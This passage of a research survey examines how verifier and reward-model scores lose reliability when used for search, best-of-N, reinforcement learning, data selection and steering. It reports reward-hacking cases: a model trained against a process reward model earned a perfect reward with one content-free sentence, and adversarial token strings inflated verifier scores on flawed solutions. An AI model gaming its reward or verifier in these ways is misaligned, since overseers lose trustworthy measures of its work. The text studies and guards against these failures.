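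## Does the score stay informative when a model is searched or trained against it?

An AUC measures only how well the score ranks the attempts in the test sample. When we use the score to search, discard attempts or train a model, we get different attempts, and the score may rank those much less accurately.

Search and training repeatedly select high-scoring attempts, which can make the score less informative about the attempts that remain. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect attempts are normally distributed with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart. The AUC is then 0.76. If we keep the top 10% by score, 87% of them are correct, but the AUC among them is only 0.60, because the incorrect attempts that remain are the ones with unusually high scores.

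### Search over partial solutions

Search methods score partial solutions and continue the best ones, so a scoring error affects everything the model writes afterwards. The table describes a search that drops a partial solution as soon as the verifier rejects a step. It uses the acceptance rates Agrawal and colleagues measured on PRMBench and assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

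| Verifier | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted | 20 valid steps: survives | 19 valid steps and one invalid: survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95% | 69% | 36% | 26% |
| PRISM | 87% | 47% | 6% | 3% |

Qwen-PRM-7B wrongly rejects only one valid step in twenty, but this search would lose almost two thirds of the fully valid solutions. PRISM is better at favouring valid solutions over flawed ones, but the search would lose 94% of the valid ones if it used PRISM.

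Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives because, in best-of-N, a wrongly rejected answer only means waiting for another correct one. This argument doesn't apply to a search that can't return to a solution it has dropped. Beam search partly avoids the problem because it keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions instead of applying a fixed threshold. When PRISM guided a beam search, accuracy was up to 22% higher than with Qwen-PRM-7B.

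Small errors in a verifier's scores can also add up when the search does no pruning. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes a sequence of letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the sequence is valid if it contains no c. The search picks each letter with a probability proportional to the model's probability for that letter times the verifier's score. With exact scores, it would produce every valid sequence equally often.

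If the verifier's score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*, the search picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The effect on one letter is small, but a sequence of 400 letters contains about 210 *a*'s on average instead of 200, a shift of almost one standard deviation. In standard deviations, the shift grows with the square root of the length. Every sequence is still valid, so the error here changes the mix of answers without making any of them wrong.

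A score can predict the outcome well but be useless for search. In a second example, the verifier gives each partial solution the exact value of the solution one step earlier. In a long solution, that earlier value predicts the outcome almost as well as the current one, so the score could have a high AUC. But all possible next steps from the same point get the same score, so the search picks among them as if it had no verifier.

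Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, uses the late information by sometimes deleting a step. At each point, it gives every possible move a weight:

- The weight for adding a step is the model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the extended solution.
- The weight for deleting the last step is the verifier's score for the current solution.

VGB then chooses a move at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If a partial solution's score is too high, VGB enters it too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two effects cancel.

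If every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of its true value and an exact check is available for finished answers, VGB's finished answers provably come as close as desired to the intended distribution, however long the solutions are. The basic version's running time grows roughly with the cube of the solution length. Without an exact final check, no method can guarantee the intended distribution. VGB still gives most good answers a probability that isn't too far below the intended one, provided the scores are accurate enough on average.

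The experiments use much simpler tasks than mathematical reasoning. In one, a small model completed strings of balanced brackets. With the same number of calls to the model, none of the tested settings of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB came closer than ordinary step-by-step sampling to the right mix of lengths, but there was no clear difference between them on the other two measures. Most of the benefits required extra computation.

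### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first systematically measured what happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect score, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which the one with the higher gold score was labelled as better. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and tracked its gold score.

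The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe this, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. For best-of-$n$, this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the change in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

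where RL stands for reinforcement learning and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

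*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the possible gain grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

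Random errors explain part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 answers then scores 3.5 above average, but its true quality is only 1.8 above average. In general, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}.$$

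Errors of this kind can make an improvement smaller than the proxy score suggests, but Gao and colleagues point out that if all errors were like this, the gold score would never fall while the proxy score rises. For the gold score to fall, some bad answers must have very high proxy scores.

A small group of incorrect attempts can outscore every correct one while barely lowering the AUC. Suppose half of all attempts at a question are correct. One in a hundred incorrect attempts outscores every correct one, and the other incorrect attempts score below every correct one. The AUC is 0.99. Best-of-N fails if any of the N attempts belongs to the small group, or if all of them are incorrect, so its accuracy is $0.995^N - 0.495^N$.

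| Attempts | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

The ROC curve for this score isn't concave, because it starts flat, where the highest-scoring attempts are all incorrect, and then becomes steep. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, more samples can make best-of-N less accurate only if the curve is non-concave. A developer can't easily rule out such a curve, because a test with 100 incorrect attempts would include, on average, only one of these highest-scoring attempts, and more than a third of such tests would include none.

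Even with a concave curve, more samples can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of incorrect attempts, and the system returns nothing if no attempt passes. On a question the model can't solve, the system returns a wrong answer 20% of the time with one attempt and 89% of the time with ten. A few attempts are usually enough for the questions the model can solve, so additional attempts mostly produce wrong answers to the ones it can't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2026) finds that the best number of attempts is often below ten when false positives are penalized.

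### Training against a process reward model

With a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning need not do worse than rejection sampling. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero, the optimal trained model gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. With a graded score and no penalty, however, the optimal model always gives the highest-scoring answer. The original model may almost never write that answer, in which case the AUC test didn't include it.

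*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward.

| PRM used as the reward | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | At most 3% to 4% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 1.0 | 0% |

With Qwen-PRM-7B, the model eventually answered every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen-PRM-7B is good at finding errors in ordinary solutions, but this sentence contained no mathematics. The trace score was the minimum step score, and there was no wrong step to lower it.

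With Skywork, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero.

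The AIME is very hard for such a small model, so even a better reward might not have raised its accuracy much. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rewards can rise without any progress than that PRMs can't help with training.

Other results are more encouraging but show the same danger. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's success rate rose early in training, but with a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, it later fell while the process reward kept increasing. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a PRM trained without correctness labels led to less frequent and less severe reward hacking than one trained with them. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the label-free PRM also gave 4% higher accuracy than rewarding correct final answers.

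Reducing false positives may help too. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of their two PRMs. The model trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with Qwen-PRM-7B, but it scored lower on two harder benchmarks, by about one percentage point or less.

### Rewarding certainty

A model's certainty is an attractive reward because it requires no labels. Training on it could raise accuracy while making the score useless for predicting whether an answer is correct. For example, suppose a model answers two kinds of question, and the score is the probability it gives to its own answer.

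| Share of questions | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 10% each |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 10% each |

The model is right half the time, and its certainty predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.95. If we reward certainty until the model always gives the answer it used to give most often, accuracy rises to 60%, because that answer is right for the first kind of question. But the model is now completely certain of every answer, so the AUC falls to 0.5. It also never gives the right answer to the second kind of question, so drawing more samples no longer helps.

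At best, this process can reach the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples from the original model. Real training could also go wrong in ways the calculation leaves out. If the reward is the average certainty of all tokens, a model can raise it by repeating itself, as Phi-4-Reasoning did even without such a reward. Hathidara's training avoided this incentive by rewarding confidence close to the actual outcome, but that requires graded attempts.

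### Choosing training data

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) tested whether a score that detects bad training examples also leads to a better-trained robot. In a simulation, a robot arm learned to put a bowl on a plate by imitating demonstrations. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. For each of seven metrics, Bedi trained a policy on the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations.

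| Metric | AUC for detecting clean demonstrations | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Gripper time and smoothness combined | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Distance to similar demonstrations | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the average clean movement | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Outlier detection | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Low variation in the actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |

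A policy trained on all 80 demonstrations succeeded 3.3% of the time, and one trained on only the 16 clean ones succeeded 93.3%. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between AUC and success, although the values in the table give 0.07. Both are close to zero, but with only seven metrics, a fairly strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Some results varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the third metric.

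Selecting demonstrations with the highest-AUC metric produced the second-worst policy. The metric gives higher scores to demonstrations in which the gripper opens late. According to Bedi, selection therefore kept the defective demonstrations with the latest drops and discarded some clean ones.

The fixed cutoff of 60 made this worse. Only 16 demonstrations were clean, so even a perfect detector would have kept at least 44 defective ones. The policy therefore depended heavily on which defective demonstrations remained. The AUC doesn't measure that, because it only compares clean demonstrations with defective ones. Keeping only the top 16 might have shown a closer relationship between AUC and success.

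In a second robot study, the best offline result did coincide with the best policy. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a video model to predict what several possible action sequences would look like, and a reward model to score the predicted videos. A sequence with a high score could replace the original training example. They also ran every sequence in a simulator to measure its actual quality.

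Choosing by the reward model's score alone replaced 310 of 384 examples, and 219 of the replacements (71%) were worse than the original. Average quality still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460. Kong and colleagues then trained an "auditor" to recognise sequences with misleadingly high scores. They compared three training targets for the auditor, keeping the number of replacements the same.

| What the auditor learns to predict | Worse replacements, out of 111 | Average quality of the selected data | Success of the trained policy |
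|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the scoring error | 56 | 0.4624 | 75.60% |
| Whether the replacement is worse | 50 | 0.4629 | 75.85% |
| Whether a high score hides low quality | 53 | 0.4636 | 76.25% |

Ranking by average quality gives the same order as ranking by policy success, but ranking by number of worse replacements doesn't. The differences in success are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the agreement could be due to chance. Still, average quality is more relevant than Bedi's AUC because it describes the data the policy learns from.

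Kong and colleagues also tested the auditor on the 310 sequences that the reward model had selected, rather than on ordinary ones. The auditor's AUC for detecting misleading scores was 0.77. Only 23 of the 310 were misleading by the paper's definition, so the standard error is about 0.06.

### Prediction and causation

To choose between finished answers, the score only has to predict which one is right, but changing the model to raise the score works only if the same changes also improve the answers.

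A developer can raise a probe's score directly by steering the model. A linear probe calculates its score from the activations $h$ as $w \cdot h$, so adding a positive multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes always raises the score. Whether the answers improve depends on what the direction $w$ represents. Bulut's probe, for example, mainly detected which problems were easy. Steering along its direction might give a hard problem the score of an easy one without making the problem any easier to solve.

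A direction that reflects the model's own behaviour is a better candidate for steering. Kirin's probe seemed to detect attempts in which the model was about to answer too soon, and delaying the answer could plausibly help. But Kirin's efforts to improve generation failed. The direction may reflect a decision without controlling it, or pushing the model along it may disturb other things the model depends on.

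Tiwari and colleagues' attacks on PRMs show how completely a score can come apart from correctness when someone pushes it directly. They searched for 100 tokens that would raise the PRM's score when added to flawed solutions. On new problems, the same tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924 with Skywork-1.5B, but only from 0.320 to 0.377 with the 7-billion-parameter version. With Qwen-PRM-7B, the average score fell slightly. Yet Qwen-PRM-7B was the one whose reward reached 1.0 for an empty sentence during training, so resistance to one kind of pressure doesn't guarantee resistance to another. (Each test used only eight solutions.)

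A convincing steering test would compare answers to the same questions with no push, a push along the probe's direction, a push the opposite way, and an equally large push in a random direction. If only the push along the probe's direction raises accuracy, that direction probably matters. If the random push has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the probe's direction.

### Measuring the score again

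To support any of these uses, researchers need to recalculate the AUC on the changed outputs and grade the final answers independently.

| Use | What to score and grade |
|---|---|
| Search | Finished solutions, and a random sample of dropped ones that the model is allowed to finish |
| Training | Answers to new questions at several points during training |
| Data selection | The selected examples, and the answers or actions of the model trained on them |
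| Steering | Answers with and without the push |

Checking the solutions that a search drops is important because the search doesn't otherwise show which of them would have been correct. Measuring accuracy repeatedly during training makes it possible to stop near the peak, before accuracy starts to fall.

Researchers need both the AUC and the accuracy because, as in the certainty example, training can improve a model's answers while making the score useless for deciding which answers to trust.

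Grades for the final answers must come from something other than the score that guided the search or training, such as a reference answer or an exact check. If Tiwari and colleagues had used Qwen-PRM-7B to grade the model they trained with it, the model would have received a perfect grade without solving any problems.
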